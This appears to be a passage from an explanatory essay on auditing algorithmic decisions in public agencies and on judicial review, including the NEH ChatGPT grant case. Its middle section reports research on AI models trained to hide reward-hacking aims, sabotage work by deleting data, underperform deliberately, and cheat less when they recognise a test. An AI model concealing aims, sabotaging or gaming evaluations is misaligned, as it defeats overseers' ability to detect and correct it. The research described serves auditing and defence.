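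Adding metrics also creates problems. If a system hasn't changed, 100 independent tests that each have a 5% false-alarm rate will produce about five false alarms. Small groups are a bigger problem. Ten yes-or-no characteristics divide applicants into 1,024 combinations, so a million decisions a year give fewer than 1,000 per combination on average. By the earlier calculation, detecting a one-percentage-point rise in denials takes about 14,750 decisions from each period.

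Fairness metrics can also conflict. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, reported in 2016 that COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending, wrongly labelled Black defendants as high risk nearly twice as often as White defendants. As Narayanan notes, COMPAS did meet another fairness standard, calibration, which requires a given score to correspond to the same risk in both groups. When the groups reoffend at different rates, a tool generally can't both be calibrated and wrongly label the two groups at equal rates, so somebody has to choose between these standards.

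Better access would mainly help auditors identify bad proxies. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* has evaluators ask whether the quantity a model predicts is an appropriate stand-in for patients' needs. Anyone with the design documents for the algorithm Obermeyer studied could have asked this before any patient received a score. Testing whether a proxy is bad requires patient records, but not always many. AEquity's developers, who built the tool to find biased data, examined the same problem with 1,024 patients, 3% of those available, and compared total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions as possible targets. But auditors need data on the alternative target, and medical histories are more sensitive than risk scores. Zaccour and colleagues found that anonymising individual records can make audit results unreliable. Letting auditors use the full records in a secure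 room avoids part of that problem, at some expense.

An agency can also use complaints to choose what its auditors measure. This costs little because the agency already has the complaints, and it would probably expose the paperwork problem once enough people wrote in about missing payslips. The inspector general who sampled Medicare Advantage denials did roughly this. The method has the same gaps as appeals, though, so it would miss wrongful approvals and cases like Ana's.

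In a participatory audit, the people a system affects help decide what counts as a fault. Rezk, Di Campli San Vito and colleagues (2026), in *All Eyes on the Ranker*, held three workshops in which 21 people examined a search engine. The participants described harms that standard measures of search quality leave out, including effects on what people come to know and how search results represent them. They were worse at detecting tampering. The researchers had manipulated one set of rankings, and participants who had come to trust the more capable model examined it less critically and missed the manipulation. Most participants were students or university staff at an event about search, so the result may not apply to benefit claimants, who have more at stake and perhaps less trust.

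Paying the participants £40 each costs £840 before staff time, which is cheap for an audit. Unpaid versions shift the work to those who can least afford it, an objection the AI Now Institute makes to audits generally. Cha (2026) writes in *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* that relying on a few representatives can hide disagreements within their own group. She is writing about personalised chatbots, but the point applies equally to a panel of claimants.

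Participants can also question a system's purpose, which auditors take for granted when they apply a metric. Amsterdam consulted a council of benefit recipients and their advocates, who opposed Smart Check because they objected to treating applicants as suspects at all. The consultation brought out this objection but didn't stop the city from going ahead with the pilot.

Auditors rely least on guessing the fault in advance when they draw cases at random and have people decide them again without seeing the model's answer. In the paperwork example, the second model issues 440 denials, of which 60 are wrong. A random sample of 200 denials would contain about 27 wrongful ones, all with untidy papers, compared with a fifth of the correct denials. Auditors could find this pattern without having thought of paperwork beforehand. If the sample also includes approvals, it can reveal wrongful approvals,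 which no applicant will report.

The reviewers have to telephone applicants and ask for missing payslips, because if they only reread the file, they may reject people with untidy paperwork for the same reason the model did. At three hours a case, 200 cases take 600 hours, or about four months of one person's time. A large programme can spare that time, but the sample would still probably miss a rare fault. If a fault affects one denial in 1,000, a random sample of 200 denials has only an 18% chance of including at least one example.

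This method is harder to use for Ana and Ben, because both are eligible and the reviewers have to say who should come first. An agency could show several reviewers a few hundred random pairs of applicants, estimate the weights implied by their choices, and compare these with the model's. But the result depends on who the reviewers are. The home-care agency's caseworkers used to choose as if need and savings counted equally, so unless someone told them to follow the written policy, they would probably agree with the retrained model and give the place to Ben.

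## Testing an AI model for aims nobody gave it

Auditors can sample past decisions to learn how a system handled the cases it received. They can also test the model itself to learn how it would tend to handle new ones. In these tests they look for *aims*, which here means steady tendencies to favour some result, such as pleasing the user, and doesn't imply that the model wants anything. Training can produce aims that no engineer intended.

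An engineer can easily test the home-care ranking by raising Ana's need score by one point, holding everything else constant and measuring how much her total changes. That change is the weight on need. But suppose the agency replaces the ranking with a large language model that reads each applicant's whole file and recommends who gets care. Any letter or medical note in the file might affect the recommendation. Suppose the model has also picked up a tendency to favour applicants whose relatives threaten to complain.

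### How auditors look for a hidden aim

The simplest method is *behavioural probing*. Auditors write test files, run them through the model many times and grade the answers. If they suspect that threats affect the answers, they can add an angry letter to one of two identical files, as in the paired test for untidy paperwork. The difficulty is that they must first think of testing for threats. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes techniques for bringing out aims that the auditor hasn't guessed. For example, the auditor can write the first words of the model's answer and let it continue, or have it write what a user might say next, which can reveal the kind of text it learned from.

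Auditors can also *search the training data*. If the model learned from old case notes in which caseworkers gave in to angry relatives, a semantic search, which finds passages by meaning instead of exact wording, might find those notes. Auditors can do this only if the developer shares the data.

A third method is *reading internal representations*. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. An auditor can train a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to detect threats from these lists. For a list $h$, the probe calculates $w \cdot h + b$, where $w$ and $b$ are learned from labelled examples, and predicts "threat" if the result is positive. A sparse autoencoder instead splits the activations into many features without needing labels, and some of these features correspond to recognisable topics. If a feature for legal threats were active while the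 model compared two applicants' needs, the auditor would have reason to suspect that threats affect the recommendation, but would still have to test whether they do.

Finally, *automated auditing agents* are language models that use these tools themselves. An agent questions the model under test, forms a hypothesis, tests that hypothesis and writes a report. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent saw signs in a model's activations that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by questioning the model. Anthropic uses such agents to examine its Claude models before release.

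### How often auditors find a planted aim

To test these methods, researchers plant an aim in a model and ask auditors to find it without telling them what it is. Samuel Marks and colleagues proposed this kind of "auditing game" in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to pursue reward hacking, which roughly means getting high scores in training by exploiting flaws in the scoring, and then trained it to hide that aim. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of four human teams found it.

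People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic therefore had an AI agent play it repeatedly. The agent found the aim in 13% of attempts, and often failed because it stuck to an early idea. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%. Anthropic had used the same game while developing the agent, so it might do worse on an unfamiliar model.

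Sheshadri and colleagues built a broader test with 56 models. They trained each model to have one of 14 behaviours, including flattery, a preference for Russia's geopolitical interests and scepticism about AI regulation. They trained it on either conversations that showed the behaviour or documents that described it, and used one of two methods to train it not to confess. An agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and an investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

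*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of Anthropic's audit on five models. The researchers had trained three of the models to sabotage the company's work, for instance by deleting data, but not to hide the sabotage. An agent produced about 2,100 test conversations, and a researcher had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs.

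| Experiment | Auditor | Planted aims found |
|---|---|---|
| Marks game | Human teams | 3 of 4 teams succeeded |
| Marks game (Anthropic) | One agent | 13% of attempts |
| Marks game (Anthropic) | Many agents, pooled | 42% of attempts |
| 56 models (Sheshadri and colleagues) | Agent with chat only | 35.5% of attempts |
| 56 models (Sheshadri and colleagues) | Agent with the best extra tool | 58.0% of attempts |
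| Hardest of the 56 (Sheshadri and colleagues) | Agent, average over tools | 22.2% of attempts |
| Saboteurs (Treutlein and colleagues) | Agent alone | 1 of 3 |
| Saboteurs (Treutlein and colleagues) | Agent and researcher | 3 of 3 |

The researcher also cleared both harmless models. The agent had flagged the incriminating conversations with the other two saboteurs, but lost that evidence when it averaged scores over thousands of conversations and summarised them. The researcher found it by reading the highest-scoring conversations. An agency that received only the agent's summary would have passed two of the three saboteurs.

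Experiments have given different results on how much access an auditor needs. Anthropic found that searching the training data and reading internal representations were key to winning the Marks game. In the test with 56 models, the best tools only varied the prompts, but the agent could not search any training data. For one version of the model that was sceptical about AI regulation, chat alone revealed the aim in 1 of 16 attempts. A sparse autoencoder raised this to 8, and two of the prompting tools raised it to 15. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite a 2025 game in which prompting was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed. An outsider who can only send prompts can therefore find some hidden aims, but may miss a model that does badly on purpose.

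### Why a planted aim doesn't show what auditors miss

Auditors can't use these success rates to estimate how many unintended aims remain, because they may find unintended aims at a different rate from planted ones. Suppose auditors find 58% of planted aims, and then find seven unintended ones in a real model. If they find unintended aims at the same rate, the model has about 12 and they have missed five. If they find only 20% of unintended aims, it has 35 and they have missed 28.

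A planted aim may be easier or harder to find than one that emerged gradually. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow training like theirs changes a small, readable part of a model's internal representations, which may make a planted aim easier to find. But they also trained their models not to confess. Nobody trains a benefits model to conceal that it gives way to angry relatives, so that aim might be easier to find than a planted one. Researchers can also plant only aims they have thought of, and any audit metric has the same limit.

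A clean result is also weak evidence because an auditor of a real model doesn't know whether there is anything to find, whereas in the test with 56 models there always was. Suppose 100 of 1,000 models have a hidden aim, and an audit finds 58 of these and raises no false alarms. Then 942 models pass, of which 42, or 4.5%, still have the aim, compared with 10% before the audit. If the audit finds only 22 of the 100, as with the hardest models, 8% of those that pass still have it. Real audits also raise false alarms, and an agent that makes ten guesses about one model will usually get most of them wrong.

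### When a model recognises the test

Any test of behaviour relies on the assumption that the model would act the same way in ordinary use. That assumption is weaker when the model recognises that it is being tested, which is called *evaluation awareness*.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could tell records of tests from records of real use. Each model's score is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest ones from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than their predecessors. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within months.

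Li and colleagues measured what models can do when asked. A November 2026 OpenAI study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen looked at what six models wrote in their reasoning without being asked. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that the models mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, depending on the model, and in 4.6% to 23.5% of comparable cases from real use.

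Whether this distorts a test depends on two differences. Let $r_T$ be the share of test cases that the model treats as tests, and $r_D$ the share of real cases that it treats as tests. Let $b_1$ be its rate of bad decisions when it treats a case as a test, and $b_0$ its rate when it doesn't. If the cases are otherwise alike, then

$$\text{rate in tests} - \text{rate in real use} = (r_T - r_D)(b_1 - b_0).$$

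Suppose the home-care model treats 70% of tests and 10% of real files as tests. It gives way to threats in 1% of the cases it treats as tests and 9% of the cases it treats as real. The auditor will measure a rate of 3.4%, while the rate among real applicants is 8.2%. Using more test files would make the 3.4% estimate more precise but wouldn't close the gap. If the model behaves the same whether or not it recognises a test, recognition doesn't distort the auditor's estimate.

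The OpenAI study shows that $r_T - r_D$ can be large. The sign of $b_1 - b_0$ is harder to predict. All six models were supposed to respect warnings during programming tasks, and they did so less often in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Many had guessed wrongly what the test was about. Models that realised it was about respecting warnings succeeded 61.3% of the time, while those that thought they were supposed to resist malicious instructions succeeded 22.8% of the time. Hsu and Arnesen matched the test cases to real ones only approximately. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* adds that models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use, so a test may rank models correctly even when its rates are wrong.

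Other evidence points the opposite way. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) placed Anthropic's Fable 5.2 in an environment where it could cheat on a task. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying the environment was part of a benchmark. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the line made little difference (57% and 53%). The work took a few days and covered only one environment, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

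For each new model, Anthropic publishes how often awareness of being tested appears to have shaped a real choice during an audit. An investigating program reads the model's internal representations, and a second model judges whether the awareness had this effect. It judged that it did in 43% of the audit conversations with Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports these figures and objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, the awareness changed the model's behaviour. Without that estimate, a reader can't correct the test results.

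Researchers disagree about whether recognising a test usually has a large effect on a model's behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which models' statements about being tested had little effect on their behaviour. It also reports that an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of a model because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

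Unlike an auditor of a new model, an auditor of a benefits agency can take a random sample of real decisions, which contains only cases the model handled in ordinary use. By then, though, any wrong decisions have already affected the people in the sample. The *Calibrated Instrument* paper describes another approach, in which researchers adjusted a model's activations during a test so that it behaved as it did with real users. This requires access to the model's internals, which outsiders get only if the developer agrees or the law requires it.

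### Who may run such tests

California is the first American state to regulate who may audit AI. On 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws, SB 813 and AB 1405. Supporters argued that companies shouldn't assess their own technology, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. The laws don't require anyone to have an audit, despite that article's title. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, they require auditors to register with the state from January 2029, bar them from auditing their own earlier work, and create a voluntary class of state-approved auditors. A company may still want an audit because it can reduce its liability for harm. On 18 September Newsom ordered officials to bring some of the deadlines forward by about a year, and his order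 raises the possibility of placing approved auditors inside the leading AI companies.

The federal arrangement is voluntary. On 29 September 2026 six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed an accord at the White House that encourages them to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator" (quoted in CNBC, *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026). The accord does not specify who pays the evaluators or how much they may see.

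Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised to admit *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work inside the company with roughly an employee's access. The first one Anthropic named was the consulting firm Accenture, which it pays directly and does other business with. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, in Tom's Guide, reports that a group of evaluators had argued against such commercial ties in an open letter.

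In October Anthropic gave six researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, company laptops, office space and internal tools. The researchers can't see customer data, legally privileged information or details of the models' architecture. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), the company can't veto METR's publications but can demand redactions in narrow categories. METR can say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

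OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. Apollo Research will spend four months assessing whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and METR will study misbehaviour in one large training run. Transluce will review the quality of OpenAI's own tests over six weeks, and Goodfire will analyse models' internals. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall well short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September. The evaluators can't read the company's internal messages, may talk only to certain staff, and won't check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed also see the agreements as a retreat from the pledge.

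### Whether anyone tests for public values

These tests cover more than catastrophic risk. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models for flattery and willingness to help with misuse, as well as self-preservation (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*). OpenAI tests its GPT-6.2 models for misleading users, exceeding their permissions and breaking the principles in its Model Spec, the company's account of how its models should behave. But the developer chooses these standards, so a model could follow the Model Spec perfectly and still put more weight on savings than a home-care agency's policy allows.

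Audits under California's laws could cover more, because the laws define an audit by reference to state law in general. For example, an auditor could examine the controls a company uses to prevent unlawful discrimination. A separate law, SB 1119, does require audits of how safe companion chatbots are for children, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*. An audit of legal compliance would still not cover a change of weights within lawful discretion, like the one that made Ana lose her place.

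Auditors could use the same methods to test whether a model departs from a public standard, such as an agency's written policy. Some of the aims planted in the 56 models were political. The developer can't run this test before release, because the agency adds its own instructions, and sometimes further training, afterwards. The agency would have to commission the test and get enough access from its vendor, and California's new laws don't require the agency to commission one or the vendor to provide access.

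## What courts can and cannot review

Auditors can show that a system favours the wrong people, but unlike courts, they usually can't make anyone change it. In *judicial review*, a judge examines whether a public decision was lawful, not whether it was wise. A judge might think it foolish to weigh savings as heavily as need in the home-care ranking and still have no legal ground to intervene.

A case begins with *standing*, the right to bring it. In US federal courts, the person suing must show a concrete injury that the decision caused and that the court can remedy. The agency then has to disclose the evidence behind its decision. The judge tests the decision against one or more legal grounds and, if it fails, orders a remedy. The loser can appeal. Countries divide up the grounds differently, but most come down to four questions:

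- *Legal authority*: did the law let this body make this decision, for these reasons?
- *Fair procedure*: did people get notice, reasons and a chance to respond?
- *Rationality*: did the agency consider the relevant evidence and give an explanation that makes sense?
- *Equality*: did it treat people differently because of race, sex or another protected characteristic?

Ana probably has standing to sue because she lost a place, but Ben has no reason to sue. A taxpayer who thinks the agency approves too many people usually can't sue in a US federal court, because a general interest in how the government spends money doesn't count as an injury there. Few wrongful approvals therefore reach the courts.

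Some countries have looser rules on who can sue. In the Netherlands, civil-rights groups and a trade union challenged SyRI, a system that combined records from several agencies to flag people who might be committing welfare or tax fraud. They didn't have to show that it had flagged any of them.

### The humanities grants case

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a US federal agency that funds scholarship, museums and archives. In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to end grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), as far as the law allowed. NEH staff rated the grants awarded under President Biden as having a high, medium, low or no connection with DEI and related subjects. Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh then took over the review. Both were in their twenties and worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which Trump had set up to cut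 spending.

*Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (Judge Colleen McMahon, 2026) describes how Fox used ChatGPT to review grants that NEH staff had not connected with DEI. He submitted a short description of each grant with the question "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" and asked for a yes or no and an explanation of under 120 characters. He did not define DEI, and he didn't know how ChatGPT interpreted the term. Neither man read the grant applications. In the first three days of April 2025, DOGE cancelled more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million.

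ChatGPT answered "yes" for a whaling museum that wanted an "inclusive" exhibit, an edition of ancient Roman laws, and recordings of the Boston Pops orchestra. It also answered "yes" for discussions of Chinese American veterans' experiences, but "no" for a programme in which veterans and others in West Texas would discuss war literature. McMahon compared the two veterans' projects, much as an auditor compares paired applications, and concluded that the difference was the veterans' ethnicity.

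Scholarly associations and individual grant holders sued in May 2025. The grant holders had standing because they had lost money, and the associations could sue on behalf of their members. Judge McMahon dismissed claims about staff cuts, closed programmes and the effect on future funding, so someone who had planned to apply the following year had no case.

### How disclosure exposed the criterion

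The cancellation letters told recipients that their grants no longer served the agency's "needs and priorities", without mentioning DEI or ChatGPT. A US court normally judges an agency's decision on the *administrative record*, the material that the decision-makers considered, and the agency compiles this record itself. The government produced 27 documents, which did not show how the grants were chosen for cancellation or DOGE's part in the process.

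In the summer of 2025 McMahon issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that stopped NEH from committing the money elsewhere. She thought the plaintiffs would probably win on free speech grounds but hadn't yet shown that DOGE had acted without legal authority. On 18 December she ruled that the record was incomplete and ordered the government to add to it. The government produced about 3,700 more documents, and the plaintiffs' lawyers questioned the officials under oath.

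The new material included the ChatGPT prompt and answers, a spreadsheet with a tab called "Craziest Grants", and a list of search terms such as "gay", "tribal" and "melting pot". Michael McDonald, NEH's acting chairman, had objected to some of the cancellations in an email, but he conceded to Fox that "it's your decision". He testified that he hadn't known about ChatGPT.

This evidence led the plaintiffs to add a claim that DOGE had discriminated by race, sex and other characteristics, and it made the claim about DOGE's authority much stronger. The American Historical Association's *Major Update in our NEH Lawsuit* (2026) describes how the plaintiffs used the depositions and records in their 6 March request for judgment.

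### The ruling of 7 May 2026

McMahon ruled for the plaintiffs on legal authority, free speech and equality. Congress had given power over grants to NEH's chairperson, advised by a council, and none to DOGE. The government had also penalised people for views it associated with DEI and for receiving grants under Biden. Fox's testimony was strong evidence on the equality claim. He said a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, in which white attackers killed Black people, counted as DEI because "it's focused on a singular race."

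The government argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any classification by viewpoint. McMahon called ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument". DOGE had picked the tool, written the question and copied the answers into its lists of grants to cancel. Fox called the answers an "intermediary step", but the government could not name one grant he had spared after reading ChatGPT's reason and disagreeing with it. McMahon compared the government's argument to that of a lawyer who files a brief containing invented cases and blames the software.

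The judge's reasoning applies whether or not the officials understood ChatGPT. An agency that adopts a system's classifications is responsible for them under the Constitution, and the same argument should apply if it buys the system from a vendor. She also didn't need to know how ChatGPT had interpreted DEI to reach her decision. She suggested that its answers might have been shaped by what Fox wanted, but nobody tested this.

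McMahon did not decide whether the cancellations were irrational under the Administrative Procedure Act, the main US law on reviewing agencies, because the plaintiffs won on their claims about the Constitution and DOGE's lack of authority. That ground best fits the whaling museum, because a court applying it checks whether the agency examined the evidence and explained its decision. But claims for money owed under a government contract generally belong in a separate court, the Court of Federal Claims, and the Supreme Court suggested in two emergency orders in 2025 that many challenges to cancelled grants belong there too. McMahon held that this did not apply to the claims on which the plaintiffs won.

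She ordered the government to withdraw the cancellation notices, tell every affected recipient about the ruling, and not cancel the grants again on similar grounds. The order covers everyone who lost a grant in this way, because she treated them as a class. But it doesn't require the government to pay anyone immediately, and a scholar who wants the money may need another lawsuit.

McMahon's ruling came 13 months after the cancellations and a year after the first suit. By comparison, the authorities took more than two years to act on a sound outside warning in each of the Robodebt, Dutch childcare benefits and Horizon cases. An appeal could still undo the ruling. WTOP reported that day that it was not clear whether the government would appeal. The government had 60 days to decide, and its strongest argument would probably be that the case belonged in a different court.

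This was a favourable case for judicial review. The people harmed knew about the decision, belonged to organisations that could pay for a lawsuit, and could obtain a criterion that an official had typed in plain English. If the home-care agency retrains its ranking, no email will record that need now counts for 0.5. Disclosure would give Ana's lawyers a model and some files, from which they would have to work out the weights themselves.

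### Which kinds of divergence each ground can reach

The table summarises how far each ground extends, mostly under American law.

| Ground | Unlawful criterion | Bad proxy | Change of weights within discretion | Pattern across many decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | Yes | If the law defines what the agency must measure | No, unless the wrong body made the change | Rarely |
| Fair procedure | Helps to expose it | Helps to expose it | If the change required public notice | Rarely |
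| Rationality | Yes | If the agency ignored clear evidence | If the agency can't explain the change | If someone can prove the pattern |
| Equality | Yes, if it concerns a protected group | Usually only with proof of intent | No | Usually only with proof of intent |

Courts can reject a bad proxy when the law specifies what the proxy is supposed to measure. Robodebt's income averages were unlawful because the law required people's actual fortnightly income. A similar problem arose in South Africa, where the government pays a small monthly relief grant to people with almost no income. It checked applicants' bank accounts automatically and could treat any deposit as income, even a loan or a gift from a relative. In January 2025 the High Court in Pretoria found that the grant's rules defined income too broadly and that the government could not require people to apply online. The government applied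 for leave to appeal, which in South Africa normally suspends a court's order, so people who win in court can wait a long time for any benefit.

The Dutch government refused to disclose the risk model used in its SyRI system, arguing that people could use it to avoid detection. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague held that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights, because nobody could check how the system worked and the court therefore could not tell whether its intrusion into people's lives was justified. The government did not appeal. The highest Dutch administrative court, by contrast, upheld ruinous orders to repay childcare benefits for years before it changed course in October 2019.

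American courts have tolerated more secrecy. Eric Loomis received a six-year prison sentence in Wisconsin after the judge saw his score from COMPAS, the tool for predicting reoffending. The tool's maker would not reveal how COMPAS weighed his answers. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider such scores as long as the score didn't determine the sentence. It also required a written warning about the tool's limits. The warning helps only if judges heed it, and automation bias is a reason to doubt that they always will.

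Houston's school district used secret software to estimate how much each teacher improved pupils' test results, and could dismiss teachers with low scores. In 2017 a federal judge let the teachers' claim of unfair procedure go to trial because they had no way to check whether their scores were correct. The judge rejected their argument that the scores were too irrational to use at all, because the Constitution lets a government use crude tools. The district then settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers on the basis of scores they couldn't verify. The teachers gained a way to challenge a wrong calculation, but the court did not rule on whether the software measured good teaching.

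The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to "solely" automated decisions. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, argued that it only calculated scores and that banks made the decisions. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The right would therefore probably still apply if a clerk signed whatever an automated home-care ranking recommended.

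In the case against Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a woman was refused a phone contract worth €10 a month because of her credit score. In February 2025 the court held that she was entitled to an understandable account of how the company had used her data, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. Explaining how different data would have changed the result might be acceptable. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the material to a regulator or court, which decides what the person may see.

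Such an explanation could help Ana. Her savings score was 3, and under the new weights she would have beaten Ben with a score above 5. She still wouldn't learn that the weights had changed, but her lawyer could ask why savings decided the outcome under a policy that puts need first.

A court can make an agency announce and defend a new criterion without deciding whether the criterion is good. The closest case to Ana's is a procedural ruling in Arkansas. The state had replaced nurses' judgement with an algorithm that set how many hours of home care disabled people received, and many of them had their hours cut. In 2018 a state judge struck the change down because the agency had not given the public proper notice of it. The agency introduced another assessment tool the following year.

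### Proving discrimination from statistics

Many departures from public values show up only in statistics, and the leading American precedent on such evidence is discouraging. Warren McCleskey, a Black man, was sentenced to death in Georgia for killing a white police officer. His lawyers relied on a study of more than 2,000 murder cases. Defendants received a death sentence in 11% of cases with white victims and 1% of cases with Black victims. After the researchers accounted for 39 other factors, the odds of a death sentence were still 4.3 times as high when the victim was white.

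In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), the Supreme Court assumed that the study was sound but ruled 5–4 against McCleskey. He had to prove that someone in his own case had acted with a discriminatory purpose. The majority reasoned that each jury is different and weighs many facts, so a statewide pattern revealed little about one jury. Justice Lewis Powell, who wrote the opinion, later told his biographer that he would change his vote.

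Part of this reasoning does not apply well to AI. When a single model ranks every applicant, every case has the same decision-maker, so a pattern across its decisions is good evidence of how it treated Ana. Lawyers can also change one fact in her file and run the model again, which they cannot do with a jury.

The purpose requirement is a bigger obstacle. The Supreme Court has held that discriminatory purpose means an official chose a policy at least partly *because of* its effect on a group, not merely despite it. The health algorithm that used cost in place of need gave sick Black patients less help, but no evidence showed that its designers intended this, so a constitutional claim would probably have failed. The humanities plaintiffs avoided the problem because DOGE's lists and explanations named the protected groups.

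Some American statutes go further and forbid policies with a *disparate impact*, which harm one group disproportionately without adequate justification, whatever their purpose. The federal government has largely stopped enforcing this ban. In April 2025 Trump ordered agencies to give such cases low priority, and in December the Justice Department repealed its disparate-impact rules for organisations that receive federal money.

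Whether people can sue over disparate impact depends on the type of decision. Job applicants can still sue an employer, because Congress wrote that right into employment law. Since a 2001 Supreme Court ruling, people in programmes that receive federal money have been unable to sue over disparate racial impact under the main civil-rights statute. They depended on federal agencies to act for them. If the home-care ranking disadvantaged Black applicants through a carelessly chosen proxy, Ana might have the statistics to prove it but nobody to enforce the rule. State law might help her, depending on where she lives.

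### Why a lawful change of weights can survive

The statute in the home-care example requires the agency to consider both need and savings but sets no ratio between them. A judge who ordered the agency to restore the old weights would be making a choice that the legislature left to the agency. Judges are usually right to avoid this, because they see one dispute at a time, they don't manage the budget, and voters can't easily remove them.

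Ana still has an argument, because the agency's written policy puts need first. If the policy is binding, she can ask the court to enforce it. If it is only guidance, American courts still generally expect an agency to acknowledge a change in its approach and give a reason for it. The agency couldn't do so, because nobody knew about the change. A judge might well cancel the decision against her and send it back to the agency.

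But the agency could then publish a new policy that gives need and savings equal weight, explaining that the savings will pay for care for more people. That would probably be lawful, and Ana would lose again. She would still have forced a named official to choose the weights and defend them. Whether that choice matches what the public wants would be a political question.

The humanities ruling has the same limit. McMahon accepted that a new administration could prefer different scholarship, as long as it followed the statute and the Constitution. NEH could therefore use an AI system to favour military history over literature in its next grants, and few people who disliked the result would have a legal case. If the system had acquired that preference without anyone intending it, a court would be unlikely to find out.

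There is a reasonable case for courts leaving policy choices to officials, but it assumes that somebody made a choice that voters can judge. When retraining changes the weights in an AI system, a court may leave the matter to officials who don't know there is anything to decide.

### Three proposals for courts

Caputo's *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* makes three proposals that would help courts review agencies' use of AI. The first is to add a *dossier* for each AI system to the administrative record, covering its purpose, tests, monitoring and versions. The second would require an agency to go through a new process when a model changes materially. The third is *deference to audit*, under which judges would give more weight to an agency's decisions if it had tested its system in a way outsiders can check.

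In the humanities case, a proper dossier would have contained the ChatGPT prompt from the start. The order that led to the prompt's disclosure came more than seven months after the plaintiffs sued. But DOGE didn't tell NEH's chairman that it was using ChatGPT, so it might not have written a dossier either. The requirement would work better if judges could set aside a decision simply because the dossier was missing. Otherwise, the agencies that complied would mostly be those that already keep good records.

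Only the rule about material changes could reach Ana's case, but its value depends on the definition of "material". A test based on approval rates would miss the new weights, because the number of home-care places is fixed. A better test would count how many results change when the old and new versions rank the same files.

Even that test could miss a series of small updates. Suppose the law requires a new process when an update changes more than 5% of results, and the agency makes 12 updates that each change 1%. None reaches the threshold, but together they could change up to 12%. The agency should therefore compare each version with the last one that went through the full process.

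A strict rule also has drawbacks. Public consultation can take months, and an agency might keep a faulty model to avoid it. Vendors may also update a model without telling the agency. A sensible rule would let the agency fix an urgent fault first and consult afterwards, though some agencies might then call every change urgent.

The riskiest proposal is for courts to defer to audits, because a court would then miss whatever the auditors failed to measure. The benefit model that penalised untidy paperwork would pass an audit of accuracy and parity. If a court deferred to that audit, someone wrongly denied benefits over a missing payslip would be worse off than if nobody had audited the model.

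Judges could reduce this risk by deferring only on the questions that an audit answered. They would defer to the benefits agency on an alleged gap between the ethnic groups, but not on a complaint about paperwork. The dossier could list what the auditors hadn't tested, which would at least show claimants where to look. Judges could defer more broadly to an agency that also had people re-decide a random sample of cases, since that method can find faults that nobody thought to test for. The proposal would then reward agencies for testing without protecting them from complaints about what they hadn't tested.

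### Katyal's case for closer review

In *Democracy & Distrust in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the law professor Sonia Katyal argues that courts should be less deferential. She starts from an established argument in American constitutional law that courts should usually defer to elected legislatures but look more closely when the political process fails to protect minorities. Katyal argues that AI creates similar risks because private companies make decisions that affect the public, systems judge people by predictions drawn from data about others, and automation reduces the role of accountable people. She would revive the constitutional guarantees of fair procedure and equality to address these risks.

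Her argument is strongest on disclosure. A minority can organise against a statute because its members can read it. The Houston teachers couldn't read the software that scored them, and the humanities scholars learned why they had lost their grants only because a judge refused to accept the government's first 27 documents. Politics is unlikely to correct a criterion that people can't see, so courts have good reason to insist on seeing it.

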